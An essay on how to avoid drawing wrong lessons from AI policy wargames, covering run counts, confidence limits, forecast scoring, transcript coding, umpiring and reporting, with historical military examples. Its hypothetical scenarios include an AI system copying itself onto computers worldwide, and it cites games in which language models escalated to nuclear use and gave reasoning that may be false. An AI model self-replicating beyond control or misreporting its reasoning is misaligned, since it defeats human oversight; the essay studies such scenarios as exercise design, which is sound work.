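For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a research institute in Washington, randomly divided 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience into two groups. Only one group knew how far the enemy had built AI into its forces. Both groups chose similar responses to a crisis, and CSIS concluded that AI would not fundamentally change strategy. But with only about 15 players in each group, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 35 points. The groups also differed only in what they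 knew about the enemy's AI, so the game could not show how AI itself affects strategy.

Designers usually give up some realism to make runs comparable. Schneider and colleagues had no opposing players and nobody ruling on moves, which removed the misunderstandings between adversaries that Schelling valued. SIGNAL had opposing players, but its countries were invented and named after colours, and some of its players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. CSIS recruited experienced players but wrote all the enemy's moves in advance.

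Each yes-or-no assumption that an exercise tests doubles the number of versions it needs. Schneider and colleagues wondered whether an uneven balance of power would change their results, but testing this would have split their 115 teams into eight groups of about 14, so they only asked about it in a survey. An AI exercise that tested ten disputed assumptions would need 1,024 versions, so its organisers have to choose the one or two that matter most to the lesson.

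### Count the runs

Reports often note that something never happened in any run. How much this means depends on the number of runs. Suppose an event occurs in a share *p* of all possible runs of a game. The chance that it is absent from one run is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it is absent from *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing the event, set this chance to 5 per cent:

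(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For four runs, *p* is 1 minus the fourth root of 0.05 (0.47), or 0.53. If the event occurred in more than 53 per cent of runs, it would be absent from all four less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 53 per cent an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Independent runs without the event | It could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of runs |
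| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The calculation also gives a lower limit for something that happened every time. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but as few as 47 per cent of such groups might want to.

In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The limit of 7 per cent would apply if the games were independent, but three people ran them all. Avin facilitated 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. If one of them tended to make waiting sound foolish, that would have affected many of the games.

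A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per facilitator and *r* is the correlation between runs with the same facilitator. If *m* is 14 and *r* is only 0.1, the 43 games contain about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the limit rises from 7 to about 15 per cent. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Runs are also correlated when their players know each other or have read the same scenario.

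When an event happened in some runs but not others, an exact interval gives both a lower and an upper limit. Of Payne's 21 games, 20 reached "tactical use" or higher, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 76.2 to 99.9 per cent. Counting only the 17 games that certainly included a strike gives an interval of about 58 to 95 per cent. Both intervals treat the games as independent, although the same three models played them all.

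These limits and intervals describe only the game. More runs of Payne's game would narrow the interval, but they would not show how often governments would use nuclear weapons.

Counting can also mislead when people choose what to count after the exercise. Reddie and Goldblum found that women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first, and the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. But they tested six characteristics of the players. If none of the six mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would appear significant. Facilitators who search their memories for recurring storylines have far more than six to choose from.

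### Score the players' forecasts

Organisers who say that an exercise improved people's judgement can check this against later events. Before play, and again afterwards, each participant writes down probabilities for questions that will be settled within a year or so. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts (*f*) and the outcomes (*o*), where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

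Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table follows one invented player through an exercise about a stolen AI model.

| Event within a year | Before | After | Happened? | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government halts the release of an AI model | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
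| A cyberattack closes a large bank for a day | 20% | 50% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| An AI company reports the theft of a model | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.18** | **0.19** |

The exercise made the player more worried about everything. This improved the forecast about theft and worsened the other two forecasts, so the overall score hardly changed. The exercise would have looked successful in a survey that asked only whether players took the risks more seriously.

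Three questions are too few to judge a player, let alone an exercise. Organisers would need many players, many questions, and a comparison group that read the same briefing without playing. They could also ask about a few dangers that the exercise never mentioned. If players raise their estimates of those too, the session has probably made them more anxious in general instead of teaching them about AI.

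Organisers can't score forecasts about the largest questions, such as whether a superintelligence would turn on its developers, until it is too late to use the answer. They have to ask about smaller, earlier events instead, and a person who forecasts those well may still be wrong about what follows.

### Have another team build its own exercise

Repeating a game with the original materials helps to show whether luck produced the result, but it will not reveal a flaw in the materials, because the second team would use them too. A team that starts with only the question and writes its own scenario and rules is much less likely to repeat the flaw.

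League and Dawson did roughly this when they built their own nuclear game for AI players and saw no nuclear use until they gave one side an objective. If they had rerun Payne's program with the same models, they would probably have confirmed his high rate of nuclear use. The disagreement doesn't settle which game is better, but it suggests that the result depends on something the two teams did differently.

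In Schneider and colleagues' exercise, human teams faced an enemy that had just invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, and 9 per cent of the teams used nuclear weapons. Each team submitted one plan per scenario, while Payne's models had many turns in which to escalate, so the difference in rates alone doesn't show that people are about ten times more restrained than language models.

The second team should not reuse the first team's scenario, because agreement between exercises that share a scenario is weak evidence for the lesson, as with games that all start from *AI 2027*.

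### Have outsiders code the transcripts

Facilitators tend to remember the moments that fit what they already believed, so two people who took no part should separately read the transcripts and sort the events into categories chosen in advance, such as "the government tried to stop the release". Ideally, these readers should not know what the organisers hope to find.

Agreement between two raters shows whether the categories are clear. Suppose they give the same answer for 40 of 50 transcripts, or 80 per cent. If each answers yes half the time, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, here (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa near zero would mean that the category is too vague to support any lesson.

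Coders need a full record of the exercise. The forms from Intelligence Rising cover only a minority of its games and contain the facilitators' own accounts. SIGNAL's software recorded every move, and Schneider and colleagues had each team write out its plan. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive that could give outsiders access to more such records.

Games between language models produce the fullest transcripts, but League and Dawson caution that a model's reported reasoning can be inconsistent or false. Coders should therefore record what a model did separately from the reasons it gave.

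### The six tests applied to one claim

Suppose an institute runs a half-day exercise four times, each time with different officials. In the scenario, an AI system that helps hospitals set drug doses starts making errors, and patients die. No team suspends the system before the deaths, so the institute reports that governments will not suspend a dangerous AI system until people have died.

A reviewer starts by reading the exercise materials. No rule prevents an early suspension, so the rules alone don't dictate the lesson. But the first warning is an anonymous message that arrives twenty minutes before the first deaths, so the designers, not the officials, decided how little time and evidence the teams would have.

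The reviewer then counts the runs. Even if the four runs were independent, up to 53 per cent of teams might suspend the system early. The same facilitator ran all four, so the true limit is probably higher.

The institute agrees to four more runs with new officials and moves the warning to the start of the morning. Three of the four teams suspend the system before anyone dies. If the warning's timing made no difference, the chance that all three early suspensions would fall in the new runs is 4 in 56, or 7 per cent. This suggests that the timing mattered, but a few more runs would be useful.

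Outside readers then code the transcripts of the first four runs. In two, the officials tried to suspend the system but gave up after the facilitator told them they needed stronger proof. The institute recorded both cases as "no action".

Meanwhile, a group of medicines regulators builds its own exercise on the same question, and most of its teams act early. This may be because regulators are used to recalling products on limited evidence. If so, the answer depends on which officials are in charge, and the institute had invited no regulators to its exercise.

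The original players had also forecast the chance that some government would suspend an AI system within a year, before any deaths. Their average forecast was 30 per cent when they arrived and 10 per cent when they left. Eight months later, a government suspends a system before anyone has died. The squared error of the average forecast is 0.49 on arrival and 0.81 on departure. Although one question proves little, the exercise made the players' forecast worse on this one.

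The institute can still usefully report the results of its first four runs. Each team had twenty minutes and an anonymous tip. Two teams tried to suspend the system but gave up when the facilitator asked for more proof, and the other two did not try.

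## How to guard against wrong lessons when an AI exercise is planned, run and reported

The institute in the hospital example had to run its exercise four more times to learn how much its result depended on the timing of one warning. An outsider who read the scenario beforehand and asked why the warning came so late might have made the extra runs unnecessary. Organisers can take precautions like this at every stage, and many are less work than repeating the exercise.

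Two official documents cover most of the safeguards against wrong lessons, though both are about military games. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's wargames in *Defense Analysis* (2023). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) is a guide for people who commission and run games. Other armed forces have since published handbooks, including France's in 2023 and Germany's in 2024, according to *Ammo Dump*, Connections UK's online library.

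The guidance rests mainly on practitioners' experience. GAO found ten sets of quality guidance in use across the Pentagon and identified 13 principles they share, but it did not measure whether games that follow those principles teach better lessons. Five years after Pentagon leaders set out to revive wargaming, a writer in War on the Rocks wrote that nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working. The evidence for most safeguards is therefore a handful of cases in which organisers used them or failed to.

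### Before play begins

Agreeing on a written purpose before anyone drafts a scenario makes it harder to present a teaching session as a test later. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised choosing one main aim, either to give commanders practice in making decisions or to give them information for a decision. The Ministry of Defence repeats this advice. But a written purpose can be slanted. The one for Millennium Challenge 2002 did not allow for the conclusion that the concept had failed. The sponsor should therefore also write down which result would count against their own view.

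That is easier when the exercise addresses a question whose answer the sponsor might dislike. The ministry with the halt bill, for example, could have asked when a company would defy the order. The UK Ministry of Defence describes how FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with part of General Dynamics. The players concluded that merging with a different company would be better. FMC's head disagreed and told them to think again, but they replayed the game several times with different starting assumptions and kept getting the same answer. He gave way and asked why nobody had told him that the merger was such a dumb idea. One employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss." The game could change his mind because the players were free to reach a conclusion he did not want. This is a single anecdote, however, and a handbook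 that promotes wargaming is less likely to include a case in which the boss never gave way.

Disclosing funding helps readers notice a sponsor's interest, although it does not remove it. Officials at one US command told GAO that a game run by an aerospace contractor made them wonder whether the contractor was using it to promote systems it sold. They could hardly have suspected this without knowing what the contractor sold. Organisers should also disclose positions they have already argued for, because in RAND's Robot Insurgency study an author's earlier call for contingency plans mattered more than the donors did.

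Some organisations go further than disclosure. Federally funded research centres can refuse to run a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. Officials at the Naval War College told GAO that they can resist pressure because their wargamers are not in the sponsor's chain of command. This arrangement seems sensible, though the evidence for it comes largely from the people who work under it.

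Players from outside the organisers' circle can challenge assumptions that everyone inside it shares. The Ministry of Defence warns that a game may suffer if all the players are officers with similar experience. An AI exercise could include a hospital manager, or an official who doubts that anyone will lose control of an AI system. The evidence that such people improve the lessons is indirect. Missing knowledge can spoil a game: GAO heard of a research centre whose staff knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge the players' moves properly. Newcomers to AI will also need a longer briefing, which gives the designers more chances to influence their views.

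Organisers should write at least two scenarios, so that a response that works in one fails in another. If a fast shutdown saves lives in the only scenario, players will probably ask for shutdown powers. If the alarm is false in a second scenario and a shutdown closes hospitals, they may ask for better evidence first. In RAND's series, priorities changed with the crisis, so anything players ask for in both scenarios deserves more weight. The Ministry of Defence warns that people may draw false lessons from a single run, and suggests varying the scenario, the starting conditions or the players. But a second scenario doesn't help if officials ignore it, as Britain did with its coronavirus exercise.

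### Umpires, opponents and overruled results

If one person writes the scenario, rules on the moves and drafts the report, an error in the scenario is likely to carry through to the rulings and the report. Giving these jobs to different people reduces this risk. The British handbook is weak on this. It allows one person to fill several roles in a very small game, and it gives the game controller both the job of steering play towards the objectives and the final say on rulings. It does warn that umpires can become a "dominant player". An organiser who can bring in only one outsider should give them the job that the lesson depends on most, which is umpiring if the lesson is about whether a plan works, or writing the report if it is about what officials said.

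A game can produce a useful result without this separation. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game about a war between Germany and France and umpired it with his own staff. The Germans won before the British army could intervene, because shipping it across the Channel took 34 days instead of the seven the Admiralty had planned. The British then reworked their plans for mobilisation and transport. Grierson's game had an opposing side that could win, and its main finding depended on how many ships were available, which anyone could check without trusting the umpires.

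The Ministry of Defence suggests that active opposition may be the most important feature of a wargame. It prevents a plan from passing merely because nobody tried to defeat it. In an AI exercise, the opponent might be a company, a foreign government or the AI system itself. When people play the role of an AI system, the organisers need to decide beforehand what it can do and what counts as winning. A win for the opposing team reveals a way the government's plan could fail in reality, but does not show that the plan would fail.

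Even when organisers have good reason to overrule a result, a log preserves a record of what the players achieved. Each entry should include the attempted move, the first ruling, the new ruling, who changed it and why. The Ministry of Defence already asks for an audit trail of decisions and reasons, so adding rulings would take little extra work. Millennium Challenge had no such log. Outsiders know how far the official losses differed from the simulated ones largely because Van Riper wrote his own account.

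A log can also show a pattern that isn't visible in any single entry. If each change were equally likely to help either side, six changes would all favour the home side in only one exercise in 64 on average (0.5⁶). The Ministry of Defence points out a subtler danger, which is that softening extreme results towards the average ("moderation") can hide how badly a plan copes with bad luck.

### What the report should contain

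An exercise report should list its assumptions before its findings and include with each lesson the assumption that, if false, would overturn it. For Dark Winter's death toll, this required only one sentence about the infection rate. Headlines can still be inaccurate despite such a list, as the coverage of Payne's nuclear games showed.

The reported number of runs should include trial runs and any that the organisers abandoned. Otherwise, a sponsor who dislikes a result can keep ordering new runs and report the one that comes out well. If a plan has a 20 per cent chance of success in each run, a sponsor who pays for five runs has a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). The replays at FMC were informative because the team counted all of them.

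Reports should include dissenting views because people often leave the same session with different lessons. Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this point to Gordon in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. Organisers should collect disagreements in writing before the group discussion, because a senior person may settle the matter once it begins. The employee at FMC, for example, explained everyone's silence only after the boss had changed his mind.

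Releasing the scenario, the rules and the log lets outsiders look for a lesson built into the set-up or run a changed version. Archiving them is not enough. The Pentagon created a repository of wargames in 2015 but does not require most organisations to contribute to it. Several officials GAO spoke to did not know it existed, and others thought nobody maintained it any longer. GAO recommended common standards for reporting and sharing wargame data. The Pentagon agreed, but by December 2025 it had given no update on the study it had commissioned in response. Of GAO's ten recommendations, this and six others remain open. The three that the services have carried out all concern training and qualifications.

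The report should also name a person to compare its lessons with events and a date for doing so. This guards against lessons that nobody acts on and lessons that are still followed after the facts behind them have changed. The reviewer should check whether each assumption is still true and what anyone has done about each lesson. After Cygnus, such a review could have exposed the delay while there was still time to act, though it would not have replaced the staff who had moved to other work.

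### Sigma II-64 and the unwelcome result

An honest list of weaknesses also helps people who want to dismiss an exercise for other reasons. Senior American officials dismissed the Sigma games this way. The Pentagon ran these games between 1962 and 1967 to explore a war in Southeast Asia. In Sigma II-64, in September 1964, the American team bombed North Vietnam with increasing force, but the North kept sending troops and supplies to the South. The game suggested that the war would be long and that bombing would not win it. The United States began sustained bombing about six months after the game.

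*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes officials' different responses to the series of games. George Ball, a senior diplomat, asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks when a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But General Curtis LeMay of the air force, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara criticised the games as useless and biased. They complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

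Some of these doubts were reasonable. A single game cannot show that bombing is ineffective, so Ball claimed too much. At the Hoover Institution's 2024 panel discussion *To War or Not to War*, the historian Mark Moyar said that the games had mostly tested gradual pressure rather than the heavy bombing that the military chiefs wanted. The umpires also had to decide how much punishment the enemy could take. Schneider told the same audience that RAND's interviews with captured and defecting guerrillas had influenced this judgement. North Vietnam's endurance in the games was therefore partly an assumption, although one with evidence behind it.

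LeMay could have tested his doubts by asking for a game that opened with the heaviest possible attack, and McNamara could have asked what would happen if the enemy's morale were weaker. Raising doubts this way improves an exercise, whereas calling the games useless only dismisses their warning. LeMay probably wouldn't have complained about the weight given to air power if bombing had won. He may still have been right, but such arguments are better settled before anyone knows the result. Organisers can ask the sponsor and senior players to record their objections to the assumptions before play. Anyone who raises a new objection after seeing the result should have to say which assumption is wrong and what further run would test it.

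The officials had other reasons for ignoring the warning. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a study that included a 1964 Pentagon game and predicted that escalation would fail. Johnson later said that policymakers felt they had no alternative, because a negotiated settlement would probably lead to a communist takeover (Kempster, 1985, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*). His committee had not found a better strategy either. Even an exercise that nobody disputes may change little if it shows that the current plan is likely to fail but produces no alternative.

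Bad timing can also waste an exercise. The 1965 Sigma game ran from 26 July to 5 August, but President Lyndon Johnson had already held his main meetings about sending more troops, on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the decision on 28 July. Staff had planned to brief senior officials for several hours but had to cut the briefing to 30 minutes.

The games' reputation for predicting events is partly undeserved. Jacob Ganz told the Hoover audience that they had anticipated a landing by US Marines at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real one. But that date came from the background story that set the scene for the players' first move in Sigma II-64, so it was a good guess by the designers rather than a finding of the game. Schneider cautioned against judging a game by whether it predicted the future (Hoover Institution, 2024).

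### What the safeguards cost

Publishing the full record of an exercise can make officials less candid. The Ministry of Defence wants players to be able to fail safely, and few officials will admit that they do not understand an emergency law if the record will name them. Organisers can publish the rules, assumptions and rulings without revealing who said what. An outside reviewer can read the full record in private, although everyone else then has to trust the reviewer.

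Secrecy makes it hard to find people who are both independent and well informed to run an exercise. Officials told GAO that outside organisations sometimes lack the classified information they need, which makes their games less realistic and can lead players to the wrong conclusions. An AI company faces a similar problem to the Pentagon's, because its own staff know most about what its unreleased model can do but also have the strongest interest in how an exercise about the model turns out.

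Pentagon organisations reported spending at least $279 million on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and the total is probably higher because many do not track the cost. Most awards from a special Pentagon fund for wargaming were between $200,000 and $500,000. Few research institutes could afford to run a game twice at that price to test one assumption. The Ministry of Defence advises keeping most games cheap, frequent and small, which also makes a second run easier to afford.

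Qualified people may be harder to find than money. The Naval War College told GAO that it could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games, and several Pentagon organisations struggled to find people who could play an adversary well. People who can credibly play an advanced AI system are probably even scarcer. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) proposes a single centre for all the services to remedy biased and badly informed games. A shared centre for AI exercises would also help small organisers, but every exercise might then reflect the opinions of the same few experts.

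Facts about AI can also change between two runs. If the organisers update the facts and change an assumption at the same time, they cannot tell which change altered the result. They can keep the old facts in the second run, and say so, or run both versions again with the new facts. Rerunning both is more practical with a small game. Mark Herman had designed a commercial board game about war in the Gulf. The US military's Joint Staff called him at ten in the morning on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and by three that afternoon he had adapted the game to the real crisis and begun to play.

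Organisers who cannot take every precaution should start by writing down the exercise's purpose, its assumptions and the number of runs, and by keeping a log. Together these take little more than a few hours of writing. A second scenario is usually the best next addition, because it can change what the players conclude as well as help readers judge those conclusions.

### A one-day exercise for 20 officials

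Suppose a government department plans a one-day exercise on losing control of an AI system. In the original design, 20 officials work together in one room. One consultant writes the scenario, decides whether the officials' actions succeed, and writes the report. In the scenario, an AI system copies itself onto computers around the world. By the end of the day the officials want the power to shut down data centres, and the consultant reports that the exercise has demonstrated the need for it.

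The stated purpose of the redesigned exercise is to find out what officials need to know before ordering a shutdown, and when an order would do more harm than good. The department may dislike the answer because it is already drafting a shutdown power. The organisers disclose this draft along with the funding. They divide the officials at random into two groups of ten. In each group, seven play the government and three play its opponents, with advice from an outside engineer.

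At half past nine, both groups receive the same news. Copies of a company's AI system are running on computers in three countries, and nobody knows who started them. The designers have fixed a different truth for each group:

- *Group A*: the system copied itself and is still spreading, so every hour of delay makes it harder to stop.
- *Group B*: an employee stole the system and is selling copies. Shutting down data centres would cut off hospitals and erase the records that could identify the thief.

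The opponents know the truth and can win. They win in group A if any copy is still running at the end of the day, and in group B if the thief completes the sale without being caught. Two umpires who did not write the scenarios apply written rules and log every ruling they change. They swap rooms at lunch so that neither one's habits shape a whole run. Before the closing discussion, each official privately writes down one lesson and one disagreement. Someone who neither designed nor umpired the exercise then writes the report.

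The organisers get two independent responses to the same opening news and opponents who try to defeat the government's plan, and they can see which requests come up in both groups. They give up a discussion among all 20 officials, and each group has fewer specialists. They also need eight people besides the officials (a designer, two umpires, two engineers, two note-takers and an author), up from one in the original design.

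Each scenario still runs only once, so the redesign is not an experiment. If the scenario had no effect and each group had an even chance of ordering a shutdown, the two groups would still make different decisions half the time. The table lists some possible results and what the author may claim from each.

| Result | Claim the author may make | Claim the author may not make |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group knows who can legally close a data centre | These officials did not know, and the department should find out | Officials in other countries do not know either |
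| Both groups ask for a way to tell whether an AI system is acting on its own | The request came up under two different scenarios | It is the government's most urgent need |
| In the afternoon, group A orders a shutdown and group B does not | The groups decided differently, for the reasons they gave | The scenarios caused the difference |
| Group A's shutdown stops the copies from spreading | The umpire ruled that it worked, under a rule printed in the report | A shutdown would stop a real system |

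The report also includes disagreements, such as a complaint from two members of group B that the engineer had steered them away from a shutdown. The department schedules a review for six months later, when it should know who can sign an order to close a data centre. If the AI system can run on an ordinary office computer by then, the rulings about shutdowns are out of date and the department should not cite them in support of its bill.
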